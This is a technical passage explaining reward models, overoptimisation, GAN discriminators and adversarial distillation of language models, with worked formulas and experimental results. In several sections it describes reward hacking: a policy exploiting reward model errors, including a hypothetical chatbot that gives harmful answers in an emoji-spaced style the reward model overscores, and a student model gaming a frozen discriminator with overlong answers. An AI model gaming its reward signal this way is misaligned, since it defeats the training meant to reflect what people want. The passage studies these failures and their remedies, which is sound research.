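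### Why the policy drifts away from the labels

Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest. A high score can come from quality or from error, so selecting for the score also selects for error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyse a simple case in which the score is the true reward X plus independent noise Z. If both follow normal distributions with mean zero, an output with score x has an expected true reward of

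x · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

When the two variances are equal, an output that scores 4 has a true reward of 2 on average. The average true reward still rises by half a point for each extra point of score, so selecting for higher scores helps, and noise of this kind can't explain why a policy gets worse.

A reward model's errors can grow as the policy changes. The reward model is trained on outputs of the starting policy, and further training of the policy makes other outputs more common, for which the reward model has less evidence. If it scores some style of answer too low, the policy stops producing that style, with little other effect. But when it scores a style too high, the policy produces more and more of it, and nothing corrects the score without new labels.

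The usual measure of how far a policy π has moved from its starting version π₀ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = E[log(π(y) / π₀(y))]

The average is over outputs y from the current policy. If each output is 100 times as likely as it was at the start, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6.

### The gold-model experiment

Researchers had often seen policies get worse when they over-optimised a reward model, but measuring the effect with people would have taken an enormous number of labels. In 2022, Gao and his co-authors at OpenAI replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human labels for InstructGPT. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the team used 90% of them to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies. Because the gold model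 could score any output, the team could track the "true" reward throughout optimisation.

They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. In both cases the proxy score kept climbing while the gold reward rose and then fell. With d = √KL, and the average gold reward of the starting policy set to 0, these formulas fitted the results:

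R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The constants α and β differ between methods and reward models. α sets how fast the gold reward grows at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = 5. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). The team proposed the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

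Larger proxies had a smaller β. The amount of label data also mattered, though Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for its effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons instead of one did not change the gold reward, but using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

These experiments can't detect a gap between the labels and what people want, because they treat the gold model as right by definition. The gold model and the proxies were also all built on GPT-3's design, and Gao and colleagues warn that correlations between the reward models might make the results differ from those with people.

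#### What more labels buy

Four years later, Aouad and colleagues proposed the missing formula for label data. They assume that the true rewards of possible outputs are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, and in this model the labels reveal nothing about the rest. The best anyone can do is find the best of those 2M, and the expected maximum of N normal draws grows only like s√(2 log N). With a limit K on the KL divergence, the gain over the starting policy is at most

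s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of outputs relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise the limit. More labels help, but slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by about 40%.

In one set of experiments, a model with 70 billion parameters supplied between 600 and 300,000 labels (M). For the smallest proxy, with 0.6 billion parameters and labels without noise, a curve in √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the best gold reward, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line. The evidence against fast growth is much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula, since a curve in log M reached 99.0%, although tests on the two larger proxies favoured √(log M).

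The theory also assumes that reward models can't generalise to outputs that nobody has labelled. Every test prompt in the experiments was new, so the reward models' gains came from such generalisation. The theory's predictions may therefore have the right shape for a reason other than the one it gives. Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested the theory on human preferences or on policies trained by reinforcement learning.

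### Low error, bad policy

Even if a reward model is almost always right on its training data, a policy trained on it may be bad. Lukas, one of the researchers behind *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), explains why in a summary of the paper.

They measure a policy by its regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. A data distribution D is safe, for an allowed error ε and a regret limit L, if every reward model whose average error on D is at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L. Any distribution that covers all outputs is safe if ε is small enough. Their guarantee requires

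ε < ((1 − γ) / √2) · (range J / range R) · min D(s, a) · L

Range R is the gap between the highest and lowest reward, range J is the gap between the highest and lowest total discounted reward a policy can get, and min D(s, a) is the probability of the rarest action in the data. The first two factors together are at most 1/√2. If the rarest action makes up a millionth of the data and the regret limit is 0.1, the average error has to stay below 0.00000007 of the reward range. The bound is tight up to a factor of √2, so a better proof could relax this requirement only slightly.

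One rare kind of answer is enough to cause the failure. In an example from Lukas, a chatbot should refuse dangerous requests but could give a harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space. Suppose a refusal is worth 1, a harmful answer is worth 0, and answers in this style make up one in 10,000 of the training data. A reward model that scores these answers 2 and all others correctly has an average error of only 0.0002. The policy that maximises the model's score always gives a harmful answer in this style, so its regret is 1.

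A penalty for leaving the starting policy reduces the danger without removing it. With a penalty of weight λ on the KL divergence, the best policy is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / λ)

If the starting policy also gives the odd answer one time in 10,000 and otherwise refuses, λ = 0.1 still leads to a policy that gives the odd answer 69% of the time. Doubling λ to 0.2 reduces that to 1.5%. But if the reward model scores the odd answer 3 instead of 2, the rate returns to 69%, even though the reward model's average error is still only 0.0003.

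There are too many possible odd styles for a dataset to cover them all well. With an allowed error of 0.001, a thousand bad policies with no outputs in common are enough to make every data distribution unsafe, because the outputs of at least one of them must make up no more than a thousandth of the data.

These worst-case proofs show that a bad reward model can pass the error test, but not that training will produce one. A pretrained network may well recognise a dangerous recipe despite the emojis, and the theorems don't account for that kind of generalisation. Lukas acknowledges that deep learning often does better than its worst case and leaves open how much of the trouble seen in practice comes from this mechanism. The result still weakens low test error as evidence of safety when the test data resembles the training data.

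### Accurate but slow

Razin and colleagues examined a different failure, in which the reward model ranks outputs correctly but barely separates them. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. A model that gives three answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 is as accurate as one that gives them 0, 0.5 and 1, but a policy gradient method learns from the differences, and in the first case these are tiny. The relevant quantity is the reward variance:

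Var(r) = E[(r(y) − E[r(y)])²]

Razin and colleagues prove a lower limit on the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. The limit grows in proportion to Var(r)^(−1/3), where Var(r) is the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's own outputs for a prompt, averaged over prompts. If this variance is 1,000 times smaller, the limit is ten times higher. The limit applies to raising the true reward as well as the reward model's score.

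An experiment tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. Five reward models differed in how much of their training data came from the language model being trained. A sixth kept ArmoRM's ranking but gave scores that were closer together. All scores were put on a common scale before training.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs (%) |
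|---|---|---|
| Trained on policy outputs only | 0.630 | 66.0 |
| 75% policy outputs | 0.616 | 65.6 |
| 50% policy outputs | 0.555 | 64.0 |
| 25% policy outputs | 0.438 | 61.6 |
| No policy outputs | 0.314 | 58.7 |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100 |

The reward model that ranked outputs perfectly but gave them similar scores raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. The negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general, because there were so few models and one was built to be both accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

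In the first couple of passes, training on a proxy raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. The proxy contained no extra information about what the true reward favours, but its scores differed more between the outputs this policy wrote. The advantage was temporary because, with longer training, the true reward levels off sooner under a proxy and may fall.

Razin and colleagues report that a possible fix, multiplying all the scores by a constant, didn't change the pattern in preliminary experiments, and they suggest that it also amplifies the noise in the updates. Best-of-n sampling doesn't have the problem because it uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there.

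The variance also depends on the policy. A reward model that gives distinct scores to a weak policy's answers may give nearly equal scores to all of a stronger policy's answers. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models and found that the best reward model differed from one policy to the next, so a single ranking of reward models can't show which is best for each policy.

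### Labels for individual steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, which helps to locate mistakes, whereas an ordinary reward model scores only the finished answer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to maths problems. When a process reward model chose among 1,860 attempts at each test problem, its choice was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers. The two models had different training sets, so the step labels may not explain the whole difference.

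Step labels provide information that a final verdict lacks. If a solution has ten steps and a labeller marks the first wrong one, there are 11 possible results, including "no mistake", so the label carries at most 3.5 bits, compared with at most 1 bit for "right" or "wrong". Step labels can also reveal faulty reasoning in a solution that reaches the right answer, which checking only the answer would miss.

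Human step labels are expensive, and *Math-Shepherd* (2023) describes a way to do without them. A language model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's score depends on how often the completions reach the correct answer. If two of eight do, the step can get a score of 0.25. This score is an estimate of a value function. The outside information comes from the answer key, and the method uses computing power to turn it into scores for individual steps.

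### Remedies

The most common remedy for over-optimisation is the KL penalty, which keeps the policy near the kind of outputs the reward model was trained to score. The penalty adds no information about what people want. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like early stopping in their experiments. The gold reward depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whether or not a penalty had slowed it, though they caution that other settings might give a different result.

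Researchers can train an ensemble of several reward models on the same labels and treat disagreement among them as a warning. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024), Coste, Anwar and colleagues report that combining the scores cautiously, for example by taking the lowest one, almost eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling and improved performance by up to 70%. An ensemble adds no new labels, so disagreement only shows where the existing labels leave the score open, and it misses mistakes that all the models share. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found such mistakes even among reward models that started from separate pretraining runs.

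Miao and colleagues compress the reward model's representation of each output, keeping what helps to predict the labels and discarding the rest, in the hope of removing accidental features such as length. GPT-4 judged answers to requests for help from a policy trained with this method against those from a policy trained on a standard reward model. The policy trained with the new method won 54.5% of comparisons and lost 12.0%. Against a policy trained on a standard reward model with a KL penalty, it won 49.0% and lost 19.5%.

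Fresh labels on the current policy's outputs add information about the kinds of output the policy has moved toward. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that retraining the reward model k times, at equal intervals on the way to the same distance d, would raise the final gold reward by β · d · log k. Each doubling of the number of rounds would add the same amount.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a simulated labeller, collecting preferences on 1,000 instructions each time. Over-optimisation tended to decrease from round to round, but for most versions of the method the gains faded after the third. Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest ones, presumably because a model trained only on new labels can lose information that the earlier labels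 provided. Policies that restarted from the original model each round did reliably well, while those that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover. Some over-optimisation remained after four rounds in every version tested.

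## Discriminators in adversarial training

A discriminator learns from real examples instead of ratings or comparisons. The examples can be photographs, an expert's demonstrations or another model's answers. Developers usually keep training the discriminator as the policy changes, whereas they often train a reward model only once.

### The two-player objective

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the GAN in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. The generator G turns random noise z into an output G(z), such as an image. The discriminator D estimates the probability that an output x is real. Both networks train on the same quantity:

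V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over real examples and the second is over random noise. Logarithms in this section are natural, except where an amount is in bits. V is high when D assigns probabilities near 1 to real examples and near 0 to generated ones, so the discriminator's updates raise V and the generator's updates lower it.

For a fixed generator, one can work out the best discriminator one output at a time. Let p_data(x) and p_gen(x) be the probabilities of x in the real data and from the generator. The output x then contributes p_data(x) · log D(x) + p_gen(x) · log(1 − D(x)) to V, which is highest at

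D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x))

The best discriminator compares how often an output appears in the real data with how often the generator produces it, which isn't the same as judging its quality. A flawless image gets a low score if the generator produces it far more often than it appears in the real data.

With this discriminator, V equals −log 4 + 2 · JS, where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

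JS = ½ · KL(p_data ‖ m) + ½ · KL(p_gen ‖ m), with m = (p_data + p_gen) / 2

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) is zero only if the generator matches the data exactly, in which case the optimal discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere. If a fair coin toss decides whether to show a real or a generated example, JS is the information, in bits, that the example carries about the toss, so it can't exceed 1 bit.

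### A generator with two possible outputs

Suppose only two outputs exist, A and B. They are equally common in the real data, but the generator produces A 90% of the time.

| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in the real data | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability from the generator | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Best discriminator D | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| log(1 − D) | −0.44 | −1.79 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.15 bits here. The generator lowers the value function V by producing outputs with a low log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an output is real. Training therefore makes B more likely, as it should.

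If the discriminator stayed fixed, however, the generator would do best by producing only B, so the discriminator has to be updated as the generator changes. Once the generator produces B 60% of the time, the best discriminator gives A 0.56 and B 0.45, which pushes the generator back towards A. Goodfellow and colleagues updated each network once in turn, and warned that training the generator too long against an outdated discriminator can leave its output with too little variety.

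"Generative Adversarial Nets" also proposes a different generator objective for early training, when generated images are easy to spot. Suppose the discriminator D gives a generated image a 0.01 probability of being real. The slope of log(1 − D) with respect to the discriminator's raw score, before conversion to a probability, is only −0.01, so the generator hardly learns. The slope of log D is 0.99. Training the generator to raise log D therefore gives it a much stronger signal at the start and leads to the same end point.

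### What reaches the generator

The generator learns only from the discriminator's gradient and never receives a real image. The gradient specifies how the discriminator's output would change if each pixel value in the generated image changed slightly. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, it has 3,072 entries, so it is far more detailed than a single reward. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that this indirect training may help, since it doesn't copy parts of real images directly into the generator's weights.

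In a GAN, the information about what photographs look like comes from the real images used to train the discriminator. If developers trained the discriminator on generated images alone, its optimal output would be 0 for every image, which would give the generator no signal favoring one image over another. If they put generated images in place of the real ones and still labeled them real, the optimal output would be 1/2 for every image, with the same result. By contrast, two copies of a chess program can learn by playing each other because the rules determine who won.

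If developers freeze a discriminator after training it on real images, it retains what it learned, but its scores are valid only for the generator it trained against. In the example above, training a generator on the frozen scores of 0.36 and 0.83 would still lead it to produce only B.

#### Too few examples

A discriminator can memorise a small dataset. *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2020) showed this by training the image generator StyleGAN2 on face photograph sets of different sizes. Image quality improved at first and then got worse, sooner with smaller sets. Meanwhile, the discriminator became increasingly confident about its training photographs but scored other real photographs much like generated ones. It had learned to recognise particular pictures, which doesn't help a generator that should produce new faces.

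"Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data" introduced a method that makes training images harder for the discriminator to memorise. The method randomly alters both real and generated images, for instance by rotating them or changing their colours, before the discriminator receives them. It does this more often when the discriminator shows signs of memorising. The method often matched StyleGAN2's earlier results with about a tenth as many images.

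#### Too little capacity

The proof that a GAN recovers the data distribution assumes a discriminator that can represent any function. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) notes that with a weaker discriminator, the generator minimises only a lower bound on the Jensen-Shannon divergence. A low bound may therefore mean that the generator is good or that the discriminator has missed the generator's faults.

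Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets*, worked out how much a discriminator can miss. Suppose it has p weights, and the generator merely picks at random from m stored real images. If m is at least about

p · log p / ε²

then, with high probability, no discriminator of that size has an average output on the stored images that differs by more than ε from its average on all real images. The formula leaves out a constant and some details inside the logarithm.

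The proof uses a counting argument. At a given precision, p weights allow only about e^(p log p) different discriminators. For any one of them, the chance that its average output on m random images differs from its average on the full distribution by more than ε falls exponentially with mε². Once mε² is larger than p log p, probably no discriminator of this size can distinguish the stored images from the full distribution by more than ε, even if it is trained on more real images.

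With a million weights, ε = 0.1 and a constant of 1, however, m is about 1.4 billion. The theorem proves that a generator's output can have limited variety without the discriminator detecting it, but it does not prove that this happens with trained generators.

In *Do GANs Actually Learn the Distribution?* (2017), Arora and Zhang used the birthday paradox to estimate how many distinct images a generator can produce. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, although there are 365 days to choose from. Likewise, a generator with N equally likely images has an even chance of producing a duplicate within about 1.2 · √N images. Arora and Zhang had a program pick out the most similar pairs in a batch, then checked them by eye for duplicates.

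For one standard face generator, batches of about 400 images contained a duplicate at least half the time. This suggests that the generator could produce roughly 115,000 different faces, fewer than the approximately 200,000 photographs in its training set. The true number could be higher, because a generator that produces some faces much more often than others will produce duplicates in smaller batches. Generators trained against larger discriminators produced more variety, as the theorem suggests.

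### From demonstrations to rewards

The real examples can also be an expert's actions. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell described in 2000, looks for a reward under which an expert's behaviour is close to optimal. In generative adversarial imitation learning (Ho and Ermon, 2016), a discriminator learns to tell the expert's actions from the policy's, and the policy trains on the discriminator's scores by reinforcement learning. Like on-policy distillation, this method scores what the policy does after its own mistakes, which ordinary imitation learning doesn't.

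Demonstrations don't determine a unique reward. Suppose an expert always carries a parcel from the hall through the corridor to the kitchen. A reward of 1 for delivering the parcel fits this behaviour, and so does a reward of 10. Adding shaping rewards based on any potential doesn't change the best route either. Even a reward of zero for everything fits, since every route is then equally good. A reward for entering the kitchen, with or without the parcel, also fits every demonstration, but it would lead a robot that has dropped the parcel on the way to continue to the kitchen without it.

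For language models, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) work out what an ideal discriminator learns in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*. In their set-up, a student model learns from a teacher's answers. The discriminator gives each answer a score r and trains with the Bradley-Terry loss to score the teacher's answers above the student's. For a prompt x and an answer y, the best score is

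r(x, y) = log(teacher's probability of y / student's probability of y) + c(x)

The constant c(x) can be any number for each prompt, but it cancels in GRPO, which subtracts the prompt's average score. Without the constant, the score is the sum of the token scores in on-policy distillation, but the discriminator has to estimate it from text alone, without the teacher's probabilities.

A discriminator's score depends on the student as well as the teacher. Suppose the teacher gives one kind of answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, while the student does the reverse. An optimal discriminator's scores for the two kinds of answer then differ by log 16, or about 2.8. If the student comes to match the teacher, the difference falls to zero, even though the teacher's preferences haven't changed. The score therefore indicates how the student should change at this point in training, but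 it is a poor record of what the teacher was trying to achieve.

### Learning from another model's text

Companies that sell access to a language model often provide its text but not its token probabilities. The simplest way to learn from such a model is to imitate its answers. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an adversarial alternative, generative adversarial distillation (GAD).

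In generative adversarial distillation (GAD), the student acts as the generator, and a copy of it with a scoring layer acts as the discriminator. A GAN for images can pass a gradient from the discriminator back through every pixel, but this doesn't work for text, because a model picks each token from a fixed list. GAD therefore uses the discriminator's score as a reward. For each prompt, the student writes eight answers and trains on their scores with GRPO, while the discriminator learns to score the teacher's answer above all eight. Both networks first train for one round on the teacher's answers, followed by two rounds of adversarial training.

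The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, answered about 200,000 prompts. GPT-4o evaluated the students by rating each of their answers and a reference answer it had written. Each score below is the student's rating as a percentage of the two ratings combined, so 50 means equal quality. The teacher scored 51.7 on these prompts. The last column shows SODA, a later method without a discriminator.

| Student | Before training | Imitation | GAD | SODA |
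|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | not tested |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 51.8 |

GAD's lead over imitation is consistent but small, and answer length may explain some of it. The 14B student's answers averaged 439 tokens after GAD, compared with 319 after imitation and 329 for the teacher. Chi and colleagues also picked the version of each model with the highest GPT-4o score, excluding versions whose answers were unacceptably long. However, human raters preferred GAD's answers in more than half of cases in almost every comparison.

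Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison with two students and three other judges. GAD's average score was higher than imitation's in every case, but the margin varied with the student and the judge, from 2.4 points to only 0.1 in one case.

#### Keeping the discriminator up to date

Chi and colleagues also tried freezing the discriminator after training it on the student's early answers. After about 300 updates, the student had learned to exploit it by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. With a discriminator that kept training, they saw no such failure over thousands of updates. Both discriminators learned from the same teacher answers, but the updated one also learned how the student's new answers compared with them.

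A discriminator trained only on the latest answers can forget older mistakes. Ma and colleagues filled half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from earlier in training, without making the batch larger. This raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD. In one run, the discriminator's accuracy on new answers fell below chance once, compared with six times with GAD.

Chi and colleagues gave the 3B student a larger, 7B discriminator, and the student's score fell from 48.9 to 47.8. When they skipped the discriminator's initial training, the 7B student scored 49.0, slightly worse than with imitation. If one network is much better than the other, the discriminator rates the student's answers nearly the same.

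The 2026 paper *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* argues that the main difficulty is turning the discriminator's scores into advantages. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, so eight scores that differ by hundredths can change the student as much as eight that differ by whole points, even if the small differences are mostly noise.

#### Doing without the discriminator

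In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) question whether this kind of training needs a discriminator. They collected one answer per prompt from the student before training it and paired each with the teacher's answer. After a short round of imitation, they trained the student on these fixed pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other without a separate reward model.

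SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of student and test set. Training a 7B student took about 4 hours with SODA, compared with 40 with GAD on the same hardware. Chen and colleagues copied GAD's scores from the original paper instead of running GAD themselves, which makes the comparison less direct.

Training worked better when the rejected answers came from the student itself. Using answers from a different model family lowered the 3B Qwen student's score from 49.2 to 48.0. Replacing the student's original answers with its newer ones partway through training also lowered the score, presumably because the newer answers were closer in quality to the teacher's, so there was less reason to reject them.

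A fixed set of old answers works well here, even though a frozen discriminator failed. A frozen discriminator scores any answer the student produces, including odd ones on which its scores are wrong, and reinforcement learning pushes the student toward high scores. DPO uses only the pairs in the dataset, so the student cannot search for such errors. SODA depends on the teacher being clearly better than the student, and Chen and colleagues expect it to work less well for very large students.

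### Reasoning without an answer checker

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses expert answers to train models to reason. Imitation is difficult because the answers don't include the reasoning that led to them, and a model could reach the same answer through many lines of reasoning. The paper's method, RARO, lets the model reason in any way and scores only the final answer.

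In theory, the aim is to find the reward function whose best policy, under a KL penalty, makes the expert's answers as likely as possible. Each update raises the reward for the expert's answers and lowers it for the policy's own. When the policy's answers match the expert's, the two changes cancel.

In practice, a single language model plays both roles. As the discriminator, it receives a question with an expert's answer and one of its own, reasons about them, and either picks which answer is the expert's or declares a tie. It earns 1 for a correct pick and a smaller reward for a tie. As the policy, it earns 1 when the discriminator picks its answer by mistake and a smaller reward for a tie. In one setting, a tie earned the discriminator 0.55, so it did best to pick an answer only when its confidence was above 55%. Without ties, the discriminator would have to guess between two equally good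 answers, which would make the policy's reward random.

The tests included Countdown (combining four numbers to make 24), general maths problems from the DeepMath dataset, and poetry. The last column gives the percentage of cases in which the judge, GPT-5, preferred the model's poem to the expert's. The other columns give accuracy in percent.

| Training | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 1.5B | DeepMath, 7B | Poetry, 7B |
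|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 29.6 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Imitation | 40.7 | 35.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 41.3 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with an answer checker | 57.7 | 50.9 | 66.2 | not possible |

RARO nearly matches the answer checker on Countdown after more training, but scores about 9 points lower on DeepMath. The phrase "without a verifier" also overstates the case in maths, because the discriminator is given an expert's answer, which normally contains the right result. It can learn to compare results, much as a rule-based checker compares a response with the answer key. Poetry is a better test of training without a verifier because it offers no such shortcut. Rewards on poetry fluctuated during training, but quality improved overall.

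Removing old answers from the discriminator's training data lowered the 1.5B model's accuracy on DeepMath from 41.3% to 35.4%. The policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks, each of which worked again once the discriminator had lost the ability to detect it. Training the discriminator to classify answers without reasoning first lowered accuracy to 35.9%.

The discriminator remained useful after training. When the 1.5B model generated 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and the discriminator chose among them in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose to 53.6%. At the theoretical end point of GAN training, the discriminator does no better than chance, so this training must have stopped well short of that point.

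### When a model's own outputs cancel out

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) also uses demonstrations and the model's own outputs, but has no separate discriminator. It treats each demonstration as the preferred answer and a new output from the current model as the rejected one. Swamy and colleagues prove that, in a linear version of SPIN, the average update is the same as in plain imitation.

The linear version makes the demonstration more likely and the model's own output less likely, and it weights every pair equally. On average, the model's own outputs have no effect on the update, because the probabilities of all outputs always add up to 1. A baseline doesn't change the average policy gradient update for the same reason.

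Suppose a single weight controls how often the two-output generator produces A, currently 90% of the time. The update that makes an output more likely is +0.1 for A and −0.9 for B. Imitating the real data, which is half A and half B, gives an average update of 0.5 · 0.1 − 0.5 · 0.9 = −0.4, which makes A less common. Rejecting the generator's own outputs does nothing to correct the excess of A, because the many small updates from A and the few large, opposite updates from B cancel on average: −(0.9 · 0.1 − 0.1 · 0.9) = 0.

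In linear SPIN, the average training signal comes entirely from the demonstrations, for any policy and any set of demonstrations. Generating fresh outputs uses computing power and makes individual updates noisier.

The proof requires that every pair has equal weight and that the rejected outputs come from the current policy. The Bradley-Terry loss gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly, so the pushes no longer cancel. They also don't cancel if the rejected outputs are old. If those outputs came from an earlier version that produced A 99% of the time, they would add −(0.99 · 0.1 − 0.01 · 0.9) = −0.09, a further push away from A. SODA departs from linear SPIN in both ways, and GAD trains a separate network to score the outputs. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out their gains over imitation, but using the model's own outputs as bad examples isn't enough to explain those gains.

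## The argument that a learned evaluator adds no information

In linear SPIN, a model's own outputs add nothing to the average update. A more general argument reaches a similar conclusion about every evaluator trained on a fixed set of labels. For a reward model, it has four premises:

1. Training computes the evaluator E from the human labels D, the pretrained weights W and random seeds.
2. The policy starts from W, writes outputs with the help of random seeds, and learns only from E's scores for them.
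3. The seeds have nothing to do with what people prefer.
4. Processing data creates no information about its source.

It follows that the trained policy contains no more information about people's preferences than D and W contain together. If P stands for the preferences and θ for the trained policy's weights, the steps form a chain:

P → (D, W) → (E, W) → θ

W appears twice because the evaluator and the policy both start from pretrained weights. The data processing inequality then gives

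I(P; θ) ≤ I(P; E, W) ≤ I(P; D, W)

D has to include the prompts as well as the labels, since the choice of prompts also reflects what people want.

If the premises hold, the conclusion is certain. But it is weaker than "a learned evaluator adds nothing".

### What the bound allows

The bound applies to D and W jointly, and two sources together can hold more information than the sum of what each holds alone. Suppose Anna compares a short summary and a long one side by side and writes down only "left". Ben knows which summary was on the left but not which one Anna chose. If every combination is equally likely, neither Anna's note nor Ben's knowledge alone carries any information about whether she prefers short summaries, but together they carry 1 bit.

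Labels and pretrained weights can complement each other in the same way, so an evaluator can add information from W to D. This matters most when the evaluator starts from a larger pretrained model than the policy. The policy can then learn things that were in neither the labels nor its own starting weights, and the bound must include both sets of starting weights.

The first premise fails once the evaluator consults a new source. It might ask a person about a doubtful case, read a live database, search for a date or use the result of an experiment. If it finds Z, the limit rises to I(P; D, W, Z). Suppose two answers give different opening dates for a bridge, people prefer the correct one, and both dates are equally likely given D and W. Looking up the date can then add 1 bit. The argument also doesn't apply to a value function that keeps receiving rewards from new games, because its data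 keeps growing.

The inequality also sets an upper limit on the information a policy can contain, but it doesn't determine how much training will capture. On the assumptions used earlier, the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues published contain about 22,000 bits. Suppose that training a policy directly on them captured 5,000 of those bits, and that training it through a reward model captured 8,000. The inequality allows this, because both figures are below the limit. It rules out doing better than the best possible use of D and W, but it doesn't determine which of two imperfect uses is better.

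### When the detour makes no difference

Swamy and colleagues also prove that, under ideal conditions, training through a reward model produces the same policy as training directly on the comparisons.

Direct training treats the policy π as its own reward model. An output's score is the logarithm of its probability, r(y) = log π(y), which is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Training then reduces the usual Bradley-Terry loss on the labelled pairs. The theorem assumes that the separate reward model can represent exactly the same scoring functions, that all training finds the best solution, and that reinforcement learning maximises the average score plus the policy's entropy. The proof has three steps:

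1. Both methods minimise the same loss over the same functions. The reward model's scores are therefore r(y) = log π̂(y), where π̂ is the directly trained policy.
2. The policy that maximises the average score plus entropy gives each output a probability proportional to exp(r(y)).
3. Since exp(log π̂(y)) = π̂(y), reinforcement learning returns the directly trained policy.

Suppose there are only two possible outputs, A and B, and people prefer A 80% of the time. Direct training gives A a probability of 0.8. A reward model of this kind gives A a score of log 0.8 = −0.22 and B a score of log 0.2 = −1.61. Reinforcement learning then turns those scores back into probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

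A second theorem adds a starting policy π₀. Direct training is then DPO, with r(y) = log(π(y)/π₀(y)), and reinforcement learning uses a KL penalty instead of the entropy term. This version also assumes that the policy network can represent the best policy. If the starting policy in the example produced A 10% of the time, both methods would raise that share to 31%.

### The gap in controlled experiments

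In practice, training through a reward model usually works better than training directly on preference labels. For example, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that, on a set of conversations with an assistant, GPT-4 preferred the PPO-trained model's answers in 42% of cases and the DPO-trained model's in 30%. But PPO and DPO differ in many ways, so a comparison like this can't isolate the effect of the reward model.

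Swamy and colleagues designed their experiments to remove those differences. They used Reddit summaries and Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. Each model first learned to imitate human-written summaries. The researchers then trained some of the models with DPO on about 93,000 human comparisons. For the others, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same checkpoint. The policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst. The optimiser, its settings and the number of updates were the same in both cases.

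GPT-4o judged the results on 600 posts. The policies trained through the reward model had win rates 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant as the researchers varied the number of comparisons. A round of training with the reward model also improved a policy already trained directly on the comparisons, and helped it more than a second pass over the comparisons did.

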